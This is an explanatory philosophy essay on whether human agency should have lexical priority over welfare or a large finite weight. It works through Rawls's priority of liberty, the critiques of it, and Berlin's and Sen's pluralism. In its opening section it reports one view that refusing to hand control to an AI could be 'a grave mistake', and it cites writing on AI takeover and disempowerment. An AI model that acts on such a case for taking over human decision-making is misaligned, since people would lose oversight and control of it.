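# Human agency against welfare: lexical priority or a large but finite weight

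## What does it mean to rank agency above welfare?

Human agency is people's power to direct their own lives and the institutions they share. Human welfare is how well their lives go for them. The two often rise together, because people with a say over their lives tend to use it to improve them. Moral philosophers disagree about which to favor when a choice would raise one and lower the other. Some hold that agency comes first, so no gain in welfare makes up for a loss of agency. Others give agency a large but finite weight, so a big enough gain in welfare can justify the loss.

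The choice between agency and welfare is starkest when comparing a world where people run their own affairs and live with the results to one where they are much better off but someone or something else is in charge. Political philosophers used to imagine a benevolent despot in charge, while recent writers imagine artificial intelligence. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes an AI that is smarter than any person and acts in humanity's best interests. It in effect places the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. Krook calls the lost autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends nearly the opposite view. It argues that people are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, that an AI whose aims fit human interests could decide better, and that refusing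 to hand it control could be "a grave mistake". *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* adds that humanity's share of influence could shrink to very little while individual people thrive.

A milder version of the trade already appears in opinion research. In the survey experiment behind *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who learned of the benefits of AI in routine government tasks trusted government somewhat more than people who read about purely human management, but felt less in control. However, the experiment measured people's sense of control, and people can feel in control when they are not.

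### Personal and collective agency

Personal agency, the power to direct one's own life, requires both autonomy and freedom, which philosophers often separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself, which means living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Freedom is the ability to act on those reasons and motives, without constraint and with enough resources. A prisoner with firm convictions of her own has little power over her life, as does a consumer who has every option open but whose wishes an advertiser planted. Agency also requires exercising the capacity to govern oneself, not just having it. A competent adult whom a court has wrongly placed under a guardian still has that capacity but is not exercising it.

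Collective agency is the same power at the scale of a society. Beckman (2021), in *Democracy*, lists collective self-rule among the meanings of "democracy". A society can lose collective agency while its members keep a good deal of control over their private lives. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, from "incapacitation", in which people lose the power to build flourishing lives from day to day. Because disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a whole, humanity under a single human dictator would not be disenfranchised in this sense, although nearly everyone would lack collective agency.

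There is also domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. It matters for any world where a ruler leaves people alone out of kindness.

People can hand over a decision without losing agency. If they appoint an agent, check its work and can dismiss it, they still direct their affairs through it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI with the right aims could even increase humanity's effective control. Whether delegation reduces agency therefore depends largely on whether people can take the decision back. Philosophers of autonomy disagree about cases where people freely give up a power they cannot take back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some look only at how a person came to her choice. Others deny that anyone living under another's command is autonomous, even if she entered that condition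 voluntarily. If agency is a power that people have at a given time, citizens who vote for permanent rule by machines exercise agency on the day of the vote and lack it afterwards.

Ranking worlds by agency and welfare does not settle who has the right to govern. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers a role in government for an artificial superintelligence, similarly argues that better policy outcomes do not settle whether the agent producing them has that right.

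### Welfare, and the danger of counting agency twice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfare, or well-being, as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to her. Hedonists identify it with the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists with the fulfilment of her desires. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that need not be reducible to pleasure or fulfilled desires.

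A thing has instrumental value when it leads to something else worth having, and intrinsic value when it is worth having for itself. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, tells the two apart with the case of a shopper who picks one bundle of goods from all those she can afford. Suppose every other bundle is then removed. In standard economic theory she is exactly as well off as before, because her freedom to choose matters only for what it gets her. Anyone who thinks she has lost something values that freedom for its own sake.

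Agency can have enormous instrumental value, which is not always easy to predict. Sen gave India's free press and opposition parties much of the credit for the country avoiding famine after independence. In China, a controlled press did not challenge the government during the famine of 1958–61, which killed between 16.5 million and 29.5 million people by the estimates Sen cites. Yet China's public provision of food and health care had reduced ordinary mortality so much that India, at Chinese death rates, would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981 alone. Over nine years, a gap of that size adds up to more deaths than the famine caused. All these deaths belong on the welfare side of the comparison. Philosophers who put agency first for its own sake would still do so if the death tolls were equal.

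That intrinsic value is hard to separate from welfare, because on some theories agency is already part of welfare. An objective list may include autonomy, an idea for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Griffin and Connie Rosati. A desire theory includes agency whenever people want to run their own lives, as most do. Sen shows how to include it by describing what people achieve in terms that cover the options they rejected. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has turned down food. An assessment of well-being based on such descriptions already reflects the freedom to choose. Simple hedonism excludes agency, apart from the pleasure people take in choosing.

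Krook's discussion of slavery shows how easily agency and welfare can be conflated. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook answers that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. If that is right, enslavement takes away welfare as well as agency, so the case can't test whether happiness could compensate for lost freedom. Supporting the claim that no reward is enough requires a case in which the reward is genuine and the loss of agency is still too great.

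Many people say they would refuse to plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Their refusal alone does not show whether they think a life on the machine goes badly for the person living it, which is a view about welfare, or whether they care about something besides welfare.

A little algebra shows what goes wrong when agency enters twice. Let A stand for agency and W for everything else in a person's welfare. A list theorist who gives autonomy a credit of μ per unit will report welfare as W + μA. Someone who then adds a separate weight λ for agency arrives at

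W + μA + λA = W + (μ + λ)A

and has weighted agency more heavily than the announced λ. The remedy is to let welfare mean W alone and to enter the whole intrinsic value of agency in one place. The price is that W is not a complete account of how well a life goes on every theory. Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures given in 1984, supplies a reason to accept the price: persons have a well-being aspect and an agency aspect, and neither can subsume the other.

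Separating agency from welfare does not exclude welfarists, who believe that well-being is the only value. A welfarist who counts autonomy as a part of well-being with weight μ ranks worlds exactly as someone who values agency outside welfare with weight μ does, so the two make the same choices even though they disagree about whether to call agency part of welfare.

### Two ways to put agency first

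Write A(X) for the level of agency in world X and W(X) for its welfare, with agency left out. Lexical priority ranks worlds as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match:

X is better than Y if A(X) > A(Y), or if A(X) = A(Y) and W(X) > W(Y).

If agency has lexical priority, welfare matters only when options are tied on agency. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes views of this kind as giving some reasons "infinitely greater weight" than others, and finds them in areas well outside the debate on liberty. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of merely sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. The best-known rule of this kind in political philosophy is John Rawls's. *The Basic Liberties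 and Their Priority* (1981) gives a list of basic liberties "absolute weight" against reasons of public good.

The other structure gives agency a finite weight. It adds the two goods into a single value V:

V = W + λA, where λ is a positive, finite number.

The number λ is the amount of welfare per person that is worth as much as one full unit of agency. If λ is 200, a loss of 0.1 in agency is as bad as a loss of 20 in welfare, so a welfare gain of 21 outweighs it. In general, a world with less agency is better when its gain in welfare is greater than λ times its loss of agency.

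Raising λ never turns this formula into lexical priority. However large λ is, a large enough gain in welfare will outweigh any given loss of agency. On a short list of options with fixed scores, a high enough λ may still produce the same order as the lexical rule, but the two orders can differ once someone adds an option with much more welfare.

The two views also require different information. To apply lexical priority, we only need to know which world has more agency and, if they tie, which has more welfare. To apply a finite weight λ, we also need to know how much more, measured on fixed scales. Someone who measures agency from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 must divide λ by 100 to keep the same view, so "a weight of 200" has no meaning without the units.

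A "bounded" weight can mean a finite λ, which is how "finite weight" is used below, but "bounded" can also refer to a ceiling on what a good can contribute, however much of it there is. If welfare has no ceiling, a finite λ guarantees that some gain in welfare outweighs any given loss of agency. A ceiling on welfare's contribution removes that guarantee, because past a certain point extra welfare adds almost nothing, and a serious loss of agency may then outweigh any gain in welfare even though λ is finite. That possibility is close to what Arrhenius (2015), in *Value Superiority*, calls weak superiority, where some amount of one good is better than any amount of another. Under strong superiority, any amount of the first good is better than any amount of the second. A ceiling on agency does not have this effect, and the scale from 0 to 1 already imposes one, since agency can never add more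 than λ to the total.

### Four worlds

Four imaginary worlds make the difference between the structures easier to follow.

| World | Agency (0 to 1) | Welfare per person | Who directs what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run | 0.80 | 10 | People direct their own lives and their shared institutions |
| Small-loss | 0.79 | 100 | Almost as in the human-run world, with slightly less control |
| AI-governed | 0.50 | 100 | Personal liberties remain; AI has replaced collective self-rule |
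| AI-managed | 0.10 | 100 | AI runs the institutions and directs individual lives as well |

The table uses stipulated numbers to illustrate the structure of the two views, and nobody has measured agency or welfare in any such society. The agency scale has a precedent in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which scores effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence) and treats the score as conceptual shorthand. That paper separates how much influence people have in a given state from the probability that they lose it permanently, and the table scores only the amount of influence. The human-run world scores below 1 because poverty, bad luck and other people limit what anyone can control.

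For now, all four worlds have the same number of people, and their scores are certain. The welfare scores leave out the intrinsic value of agency but include all its effects on the rest of life. If people in the AI-managed world grow bored or lose skills they enjoyed using, the score of 100 already accounts for that. A reader who agrees with Krook that nobody under such management could be truly happy will doubt that this world is possible. That doubt is fair, but it does not settle which good should come first if such a world is possible.

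The scores in the agency column also depend on a judgement about how much each kind of loss matters. Agency falls by 0.30 from the human-run world to the AI-governed one for the loss of collective self-rule, and by a further 0.40 when people also lose control over their individual lives. Someone who cares mostly about private life would score the AI-governed world above 0.50, while someone who objects most to domination would score it lower, because its people keep their personal liberties only as long as the AI chooses to respect them. Any such revision changes the world's value under a finite weight, but under lexical priority it makes no difference unless it moves one world past another in agency or creates a tie.

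## What did Rawls claim for liberty, and do his arguments support it?

The lexical rule in the previous section ranks whole worlds by how much agency they contain. Rawls defended a narrower rule for designing a society's basic institutions, which gives a short list of legal freedoms priority over every other social goal. He presented it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised it in his 1981 lecture, partly to answer the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

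Rawls's theory has two principles of justice. The liberty principle, as Rawls words it in the lecture, gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" compatible with a similar scheme for everyone else. The second principle permits inequalities of wealth and position only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. The "first priority rule" puts the liberty principle ahead of efficiency, total welfare and the second principle, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberty.

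Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, uses two invented laws to show how strict Rawls's rule is. One fines people for preaching racial and sexual bigotry, because bigoted employers make opportunities less equal. The other punishes the teaching of ascetic doctrines, including those of Jesus in the Gospels, because people who stop wanting things produce less and leave less to share with the poor. Rawls's rule forbids both laws, however large the benefit. Rawls himself says that a state may not take the vote from a group on the grounds that its members would block policies that help the economy grow, or run a discriminatory draft in wartime on the grounds that it is the least disruptive way to raise an army.

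Many people would reject the draft and the voting law simply because one group loses so that others can gain. Rawls's rule applies even when the people who gain are the same people whose liberties the state restricts. Under this rule, a whole population may not give up some freedom of speech to become richer, even if nobody in it is exploiting anybody else. The comparison between a human-run world and an AI-run one has the same form, since the people who lose agency are also the ones who gain welfare.

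### Which freedoms come first

Rawls protects a list of specific liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. He gives no priority to "liberty as such". There is a general presumption against restricting conduct without a good reason, but ordinary reasons can defeat it. Road safety, for example, is reason enough for a speed limit.

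One way to draw up the list of basic liberties is to look at which freedoms successful democratic constitutions have protected. Another is to ask what people need in order to develop and use two "moral powers". The capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand and keep to fair terms of cooperation. The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. Rawls keeps the list short because each addition risks bringing back the balancing of claims that he wanted the priority rule to avoid. The list includes a right to personal property, since people need some material independence, but not a right to own factories and land or a right to share in controlling them.

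Rawls's list of basic liberties covers only part of what agency means here. He puts freedom of movement and choice of occupation under a separate heading. He also distinguishes a liberty from its "worth", meaning how useful it is to the person who has it. On his view, poverty lowers the worth of a person's liberties but leaves the liberties themselves intact. He guarantees the "fair value" of only the political liberties, so that citizens have a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence decisions, whatever their wealth. Agency depends partly on resources, so people without money have less of it. Rawls's rule can therefore conflict with lexical priority for agency. Suppose a modest limit on freedom of association would make a poor population so much richer that people ended up with more control over their lives overall. Someone who puts total agency first would accept the limit, but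 Rawls would reject it if the society already met his conditions for the rule.

None of the listed liberties is absolute, because they conflict with one another. Rawls handles many of these conflicts by distinguishing regulation from restriction. A meeting needs rules of order because not everyone can speak at once, and these rules regulate speech without restricting it. A ban on arguing for a religious or political doctrine does restrict speech. The priority rule protects the "central range of application" of each liberty, so a society can regulate heavily outside those ranges and still satisfy the liberty principle. If people in the small-loss world lost their 0.01 of agency to such regulation, the principle would not be violated, but if they lost it because one political party was outlawed, no amount of welfare could justify the loss under the priority rule.

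Hart doubted that so strict a rule could work as written. *Hart on Rawls on liberty* (Green, 2012) gives one of his examples. Most people think the law may stop newspapers from publishing some private facts, but privacy is not among the basic liberties, so a literal reading of the rule forbids such laws. Hart also objected to the phrase "the most extensive total system" of liberty in the original principle, because one person's rights limit another person's freedom, and when liberties conflict we have to ask which is more valuable. Rawls changed the phrase to "a fully adequate scheme" and admitted that at crucial points in the book he had failed to distinguish regulating liberty from restricting it. That distinction may allow the privacy law, if gossip lies outside the central range of free speech. But it is hard to see how anyone could decide what is central without asking how much each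 kind of speech matters, so some of the weighing that the rule was supposed to end takes place earlier, when people draw the boundaries.

The rule also applies only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish the basic liberties and its people could use them if the political will existed. For Rawls, these conditions depend on culture, skill in running institutions and a level of wealth that "need not be especially high". He thought the United States of 1981 clearly met them. In a society that does not meet them, the state may restrict liberties, but only to reach conditions in which everyone can have them.

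Rawls gives collective agency less support than his reputation might suggest. He contrasts his view with that of the free-speech theorist Alexander Meiklejohn, for whom self-government often seems to override everything else. Rawls treats it as one important value among several. He notes that one strand of liberal thought values the political liberties mainly as a means of protecting other liberties, and replies that even if this is right, they can still have priority because a modern state needs them for that purpose. On that defence, the priority of the vote depends on whether other freedoms need it for protection, so it may not hold in a world where personal liberties survive without self-rule.

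### Hart's two unlucky citizens

Rawls argues for his principles by imagining representatives who choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing the wealth, talents, religion or aims of the people they represent. They choose from a short list that includes Rawls's principles and utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* he argued that, given this uncertainty, they should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the set of principles under which the worst position anyone could end up in is best.

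In the first edition, Rawls also argued from economic growth. As a society gets richer, the wants that remain unmet become less urgent, while people care more about running their own lives. Rawls concluded that beyond some point it is irrational to accept less liberty for more wealth. A simple model shows why this doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose that every doubling of wealth adds one unit of welfare, and that some loss of liberty is as bad as losing three units. Making up for it takes three doublings, or eight times the wealth people already have. In a society ten times richer, it still takes eight times the existing wealth, which is ten times as much money as before. The wealth needed to make up for the loss keeps growing as society gets richer, but it is always finite unless welfare itself has a ceiling. According to Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*,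 Rawls later rejected the argument because it was inconsistent with another of his defences of the rule. Green points out that the revised edition keeps the idea about development but bases it on people's interest in being free to choose their own values.

Hart's main challenge was to apply maximin to the priority rule itself. The rule could harm a poor man who would happily give up a political liberty he hardly uses for a much higher standard of living, because it forbids his society to make that exchange. Without the rule, a citizen who cares deeply about a liberty could lose it because her society traded it for wealth she does not much want. Which of them is worse off depends on how much each cares about liberty and wealth, and the veil hides this from the representatives. Hart concluded that they cannot say who is worse off, so they cannot use maximin to decide whether to adopt the rule.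 He allowed that religion might be a special case. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Hart considers the thought that any rational person would find it worse for a believer to lose the right to practise her faith than for a relatively poor man to miss a large material gain because he cannot give up a religious freedom that means little to him.

Rawls accepted in the lecture that he had not explained the grounds for priority well enough. He answered that they come from a conception of the person "that would be recognized as liberal", and not from rational interests alone, as Hart had supposed. The representatives act for free and equal citizens who have the two moral powers, and they must secure the conditions in which those powers can develop. This gives them a basis for comparing Hart's two citizens. The poor man lacks a means to his ends, while the woman may have lost one of the conditions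 for forming and revising hers.

Rawls's reply to Hart only works for people who already accept that conception of the person, as Rawls acknowledged. If someone insists that all human interests are commensurable, so that a rational rate of exchange exists between any two of them, then in his words "we have reached an impasse". He thought the best he could do was to show that the basic liberties belong to a coherent and workable view of justice that fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. A defender of finite weight does hold that such exchange rates exist. Rawls's reply explains why someone might reject them but does not show that accepting them would be a mistake.

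### From very important to lexically first

Even people who accept Rawls's conception of the person might stop short of lexical priority. If the basic liberties serve our most important interests, we have reason to give them a great deal of weight, but that weight may still be finite. Taylor calls the step from the high priority of an interest to the lexical priority of the liberties that serve it the "Inference Fallacy". In the later restatement, Taylor adds a related error, treating a liberty as necessary for an interest when it only helps a lot. To avoid both errors, an argument for lexical priority has to show both that no gain in any other good can ever justify even a slight setback to the interest and that nothing else can take the liberty's place in protecting it.

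It is hard to support either claim with Rawls's argument from self-respect. He calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good", meaning a good that people need whatever their aims are. Without it, nothing seems worth doing. In a society where some people are richer than others, those with less may feel that they count for less, so Rawls wants citizens to get their standing from something they can all have equally, namely the basic liberties. A law that gave some citizens fewer rights would publicly mark them as inferior.

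Taylor finds this convincing as a case for equal liberties, but asks why citizens would feel humiliated by a very small restriction that applied to all of them, such as a ban on Holocaust denial for the sake of political stability. That ban would put no group below any other. Even if it slightly damaged self-respect, Rawls has not explained why self-respect should outrank every other good. Cass (2020), in *The Priority of Liberty*, doubts that equal liberties are the only good way to support self-respect. People also get it from families, churches and clubs, and a valued member of a football club may not mind that the yacht club across town would never admit him. A richer society could have more such groups.

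Whitfield (2009), in *The Priority of Liberty*, replies that no restriction affects everyone equally. An ascetic withdrawn from worldly affairs would barely notice new limits on speech and assembly, while a political activist or a pornographer might have to abandon the plans they had built their lives around. If the state compensates the people who lose most, the ascetic, who gets less, falls behind in wealth, and relative wealth again becomes a source of status, which equal citizenship was meant to prevent. Whitfield concludes that anything weaker than lexical priority leads to unequal liberty in the sense that matters.

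This reply seems to rule out limits that Rawls accepts. He classes limits on noise and crowds as regulation and allows them, yet they also burden the activist and leave the ascetic alone. If unequal burdens were enough to make liberties unequal, liberties would be unequal under his own scheme. Whitfield accepts that less central parts of a liberty, such as a state official's freedom to display religious symbols at work, might not need lexical priority. He expects other basic liberties to justify most limits on these parts, and thinks efficiency or equality could justify such limits only far from the core. This leaves an argument for protecting the core of each liberty, and even that argument depends on the claim that no other good can outweigh equal status.

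The lecture adds two arguments with a similar structure. Rawls claims that his principles make cooperation more stable, because citizens can see from the principles themselves that their liberties do not depend on anyone's calculation of the public good. He also compares a free society to an orchestra, whose members each master one instrument and together achieve what none of them could alone. Taylor answers that stability might sometimes improve if the state fined people for advocating violent revolution, and that a rich common culture needs freedom of association but does not obviously need it to take priority over everything else. In both cases Rawls would still have to show that no amount of other goods could outweigh the benefit.

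### Promises that people could not keep

Rawls's argument from liberty of conscience is better. Representatives behind the veil do not know whether the people they act for belong to a majority religion, a small sect or no religion. If they allowed the dominant faith to suppress others, they would be gambling with convictions that believers regard as non-negotiable. Rawls says that anyone who took that gamble would show that they did not know what a religious or moral conviction was.

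On one reading, this argument commits the Inference Fallacy again, since a person can value her faith very highly and still accept a small limit on it for some large benefit. But Taylor notes that Rawls often writes that the representatives "cannot" take chances or "must" secure these interests, and suggests the argument may be about what people can bear. Rawls holds that the representatives may agree only to principles that people could honour in good faith all their lives, however those lives turned out. He calls the pressure on such an agreement the "strains of commitment". A believer who expects eternal punishment for neglecting her duties to God could not keep a promise to obey a law against performing them. Taylor thinks bodily integrity is similar, because few people could accept a law that let the state take organs from living donors or forced talented people to work for the benefit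 of the poor.

Freedom of speech is a harder case. Stable democracies have considerably different laws on libel, obscenity and race hatred, and their citizens seem able to live with the differences. Taylor suggests that people might not find the strain unbearable even if they were banned from arguing for the peaceful nationalisation of industry, a ban that would violate the core of political speech on almost any view. On this reading, the argument supports lexical priority for religious liberty and the integrity of the person, but supports it much less strongly for the rest of the list.

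Taylor also puts secular moral and philosophical convictions on the weaker side, because people rarely die for them. Socrates and Galileo are famous partly because such cases are so unusual. Whitfield objects that how rare such people are is irrelevant behind the veil, because anyone might turn out to have the values of Socrates. No representative could therefore agree in good faith to principles that Socrates could not live under. This in effect gives each representative a veto, and Whitfield bases the whole case for lexical priority on it. Without lexical priority, too many people would find their society's demands intolerable, and the society would lack the willing support that makes it stable "for the right reasons". This defence is attractive because it appeals to something that people with very different values can want, namely institutions that all of them can honestly endorse, and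 does not require everyone to agree that autonomy is the highest good.

But Hart's poor man could also veto the priority of liberty. He could ask whether he is supposed to promise, in good faith and for life, to do without a large improvement in his circumstances for a liberty he does not care about. Rawls can answer that the priority rule applies only once conditions are reasonably favorable, and that the principle on inequalities gives the worst-off as much as the basic liberties allow. Both points reduce the strain on the poor man, but they do not show that it is always lighter than the strain on someone who loses a minor part of a liberty.

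The argument is also weakest where Rawls's rule is most distinctive, when the person who loses some freedom is also the one who becomes much better off. In a line from *A Theory of Justice* that Whitfield quotes, the representatives refuse to risk a loss of freedom "for the sake of a greater good enjoyed by others". It is easy to see why people would rebel against that. It is less clear what someone would find intolerable about giving up some freedom for a large gain of her own, if she thinks the exchange a good one.

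### Choosing ends and achieving them

In his third argument in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls builds the lexical ranking into people's interests from the start. On this view, free persons do not identify with any particular set of aims, and can question and change even their deepest commitments. They put their "highest-order interest" in forming their aims under free conditions ahead of their interest in achieving their current aims. Basic liberties protect the choice of aims, while money and opportunities mostly help people achieve them, so the liberties have the same lexical priority over these other goods.

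Taylor thinks this "Hierarchy Argument" avoids the Inference Fallacy because it starts from an interest that already has lexical priority. The worry is that this only moves the problem, since we would still need a reason why the freedom to choose one's aims should matter more than any amount of success in achieving them.

Taylor's answer comes from Rawls's reading of Immanuel Kant. Kant held that only a good will is good without qualification, and that happiness and talent have value only if they are compatible with it. A person with such a will is autonomous, in that she acts on principles she would choose as a free and rational being, rather than simply on whatever desires nature and society have given her. Taylor argues that forming a plan of life is a second, less demanding kind of autonomy, in which a person steps back from her desires, encourages some and gives up others. Someone who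 gave up this capacity, which Rawls calls rationality, in order to satisfy more desires would live like an animal that follows its impulses. People therefore may not trade it for anything else. They may not trade the basic liberties either, because they need freedom of speech and conscience to examine their plans, and security against assault and arbitrary arrest to have any space in which to think.

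People also need schools, books and free time to plan their lives, and these cost money. Taylor uses this to make Rawls's "reasonably favorable conditions" more precise, by comparing three levels of wealth at which the priority of liberty might begin:

| Threshold | What the society can afford | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Courts and police that can define and protect the basic liberties | Necessary, but not enough |
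| Weak substantive | Schools, media, public forums and leisure, so that citizens can form plans of life | The right point for priority to begin |
| Strong substantive | Professional training, business finance and grants, so that citizens can carry their plans out | Too late |

Below the weak substantive threshold, the state may temporarily limit a liberty if that is the best way to reach a level of wealth at which people can plan their lives at all. In Taylor's view, refusing to do so would make a fetish of the liberties, since their point is to serve rationality. Above that threshold, more wealth only helps people carry out their plans, and that gain cannot justify restricting a liberty.

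This is the most complete argument for Rawls's rule, but it has gaps. One is its assumption that wealth stops helping people to form their aims once a society passes the threshold. Cass points out that money lets people travel, learn languages and meet ways of life unlike their own, all of which help them work out what they want. If this is true at every level of wealth, concern for rationality alone might sometimes favour giving up part of a liberty to become richer.

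A related difficulty is that some liberties have substitutes. In 2003 Taylor held that even a small restriction on any basic liberty except the political ones would threaten rationality, but the 2014 restatement is more cautious. Taylor still argues that nothing can make up for a ban on discussing a topic, because money spent on discussing other topics does not help anyone think about the forbidden one. But if a state saved money by slightly relaxing its criminal procedure, which raised everyone's risk of arbitrary arrest a little, and spent the savings on the media, citizens might be just as able to plan their lives as before. Above a basic minimum of physical and psychological security, Taylor leaves such exchanges to people who know their own society. So rationality can have lexical priority even if some of the liberties that support it do not.

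The argument from rationality supports the right to vote even less well. Taylor imagines a country that lets only a random 10 percent of its people vote in each election. The sample would probably have the same interests as the whole population, so politicians would have no more reason than before to attack anyone's civil liberties, and everyone else would save the time that voting takes. People could still form and revise their plans of life as they do now, so the argument gives no reason to reject the scheme, although most citizens would have lost a basic liberty. Taylor suggests defending political liberty through the other moral power, the sense of justice, which people exercise by taking part in making fair laws. This would revise Rawls's theory, which gave political and civil liberties equal weight. Without the revision, the Kantian argument supports personal agency much more firmly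 than collective agency.

Finally, the argument depends on a view of human beings that many reasonable people reject. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for principles of justice that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. A utilitarian is unlikely to agree that forming one's desires matters more than any amount of satisfying them. Taylor concedes this and concludes that lexical priority could be only one of several competing ideas in a society with such varied views. Utilitarians who value liberty might still vote for an unbreakable bill of rights, because they expect legislatures to gradually weaken any liberty open to negotiation. They would then support a strict rule in law while giving liberty only a finite weight in their own morality.

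### Respect as a reason for priority

Cass sets three tests for any defence of the rule. It must support lexical priority and not just high priority, cover the whole list of basic liberties, including the fair value of the political ones, and use reasons that people with different outlooks can share. Cass thinks the arguments from the moral powers, self-respect and Kantian autonomy each fail at least one test. The moral powers, for example, seem to develop well enough in many societies that fall short of Rawls's liberty principle. John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to educated people. If such a system made a society much richer and everyone got a fair share of the gains, representatives who cared only about good conditions for the moral powers would have no clear reason to refuse it.

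Cass's alternative starts from the difference between respecting something and promoting it. A lottery that killed healthy people at random so that surgeons could use their organs to save several others would leave more people alive, but it would show no respect for human life. Forcing a man to have a cancerous toe amputated would fail to respect him, even if it saved his life. Similarly, a state that forbade everyone to criticise it might become so prosperous that its citizens had better conditions than before for developing their moral powers. It would still be treating them as people whose judgement it could override. A share of the extra wealth would not change that, because they would have lost a certain standing in relation to their state. On this view, the basic liberties are side constraints, which limit what one may do to people, rather than goods that a society tries to increase.

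The emphasis on standing helps with the political liberties, where the other arguments had most trouble. If some people are given three votes, a person who still has one has an inferior status, even though she can cast as many votes as before. In religion, by contrast, a poor believer who worships at the local church is not marked as a lesser citizen merely because a rich one can afford distant pilgrimages. This difference gives Cass a reason to demand roughly equal political influence without demanding that every liberty be equally useful to everyone.

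It is less obvious that respect must outweigh every other consideration. Cass grants that people may doubt this, but replies that Rawls meant the priority of liberty as a principle for a society's basic institutions, not as an account of which state of affairs is morally best. Suppose pressing a button would slightly restrict your neighbour's liberty for one day and make everyone in your society extremely well off. You might well think you ought to press it. You could still want a constitution that never allowed officials to make such exchanges, because they would abuse the power. Similarly, many people favour an absolute legal ban on torture while admitting that torture could be justified in some extreme case.

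This makes lexical priority easier to believe, but only by confining it to rules that fallible people have to administer. The button case involves no official who might abuse an exception, and neither does a comparison between two worlds whose levels of agency and welfare are already fixed. Someone could accept Cass's whole argument, write Rawls's rule into a constitution, and still give agency a finite weight when judging which of the two worlds is better.

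## How can agency have a large but finite weight?

A person can give agency a finite weight and still think it matters enormously. The usual basis for this view is pluralism, the belief that several things are valuable for their own sake and that none outweighs the others in every conflict. Some early readers of Rawls's rule found it too rigid. Taylor quotes Brian Barry calling it "outlandishly extreme" and Hart calling it "dogmatic".

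### Liberty as one value among several

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) is the best-known statement of pluralism about liberty. A person has "negative" liberty to the extent that other people do not interfere with her, and "positive" liberty to the extent that she is her own master. A nation can also have positive liberty, by governing itself. Berlin treats both kinds of liberty as ultimate values. They can conflict with each other, since a self-governing majority may oppress individuals, and with equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Berlin therefore holds that people's liberty "must be weighed against the claims of many other values".

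Berlin notes that states make children go to school and forbid public executions. Both rules reduce freedom, but people accept them because they think ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse than the restraint. Other needs can also be more urgent than liberty. Berlin writes that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine "before, and more than, personal liberty", although the freedom he needs is the same as that needed by professors and millionaires.

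Berlin insists that a worthwhile trade still involves a loss. Someone who gives up part of her freedom to relieve other people's misery is less free than she was, even if the gain in justice or happiness makes up for it. He thought it a confusion to say that she had gained another kind of freedom, such as "social" or "economic" freedom. Adding agency and welfare into a single total V is compatible with this, because V can rise while the score for agency falls.

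Two of Berlin's other claims do not fit a simple finite weight. He holds that there is a minimum area of personal freedom that no authority may invade, because people without it could not pursue their ends or even conceive of them. In his view, torture and punishment without trial invade this area even when a sovereign makes them legal. He also denies that all values can be placed on one scale, which would turn moral choice into an operation that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". His own view protects the minimum area and allows weighing outside it, but he offers no formula for the weighing.

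Berlin also argues that people care so much about choosing for themselves because they face equally ultimate ends that cannot all be achieved, so somebody has to decide which to give up. If people could be sure of reaching a perfect state in which no ends conflicted, he thought, the freedom to choose would lose its central importance, and any sacrifice of freedom that brought that state nearer would seem justified. On this account, even a wise and kind ruler could not give people everything they have reason to want, and would have to make some of their choices for them.

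Sen (1999), in *Freedom and the Foundations of Justice*, a chapter of *Development as Freedom*, compares moral theories by the information they use. In his example, a woman called Annapurna has one gardening job to offer and three people who want it. One is the poorest, another is the unhappiest, and the third has a chronic illness that the wages would let her treat. Annapurna knows all of this and has to decide which fact matters most. Moral theories also differ in which facts they treat as important. Classical utilitarianism uses information about happiness, so violating someone's rights matters only if it affects how people feel. Libertarianism uses information about rights, and some versions put rights ahead of relieving destitution. A theory that gives agency a large but finite weight uses information about both agency and welfare in every comparison.

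Sen considers Rawls's rule more moderate than the libertarian one, but still objects to giving liberty complete precedence. He asks why intense economic needs, which can be matters of life and death, should rank below personal liberties. He does give liberty a special weight that other personal advantages, such as extra income, don't have, because a person's liberty may matter more to her society than she would allow for when judging how well off she is. But that weight is not large enough for liberty to override life-and-death economic needs.

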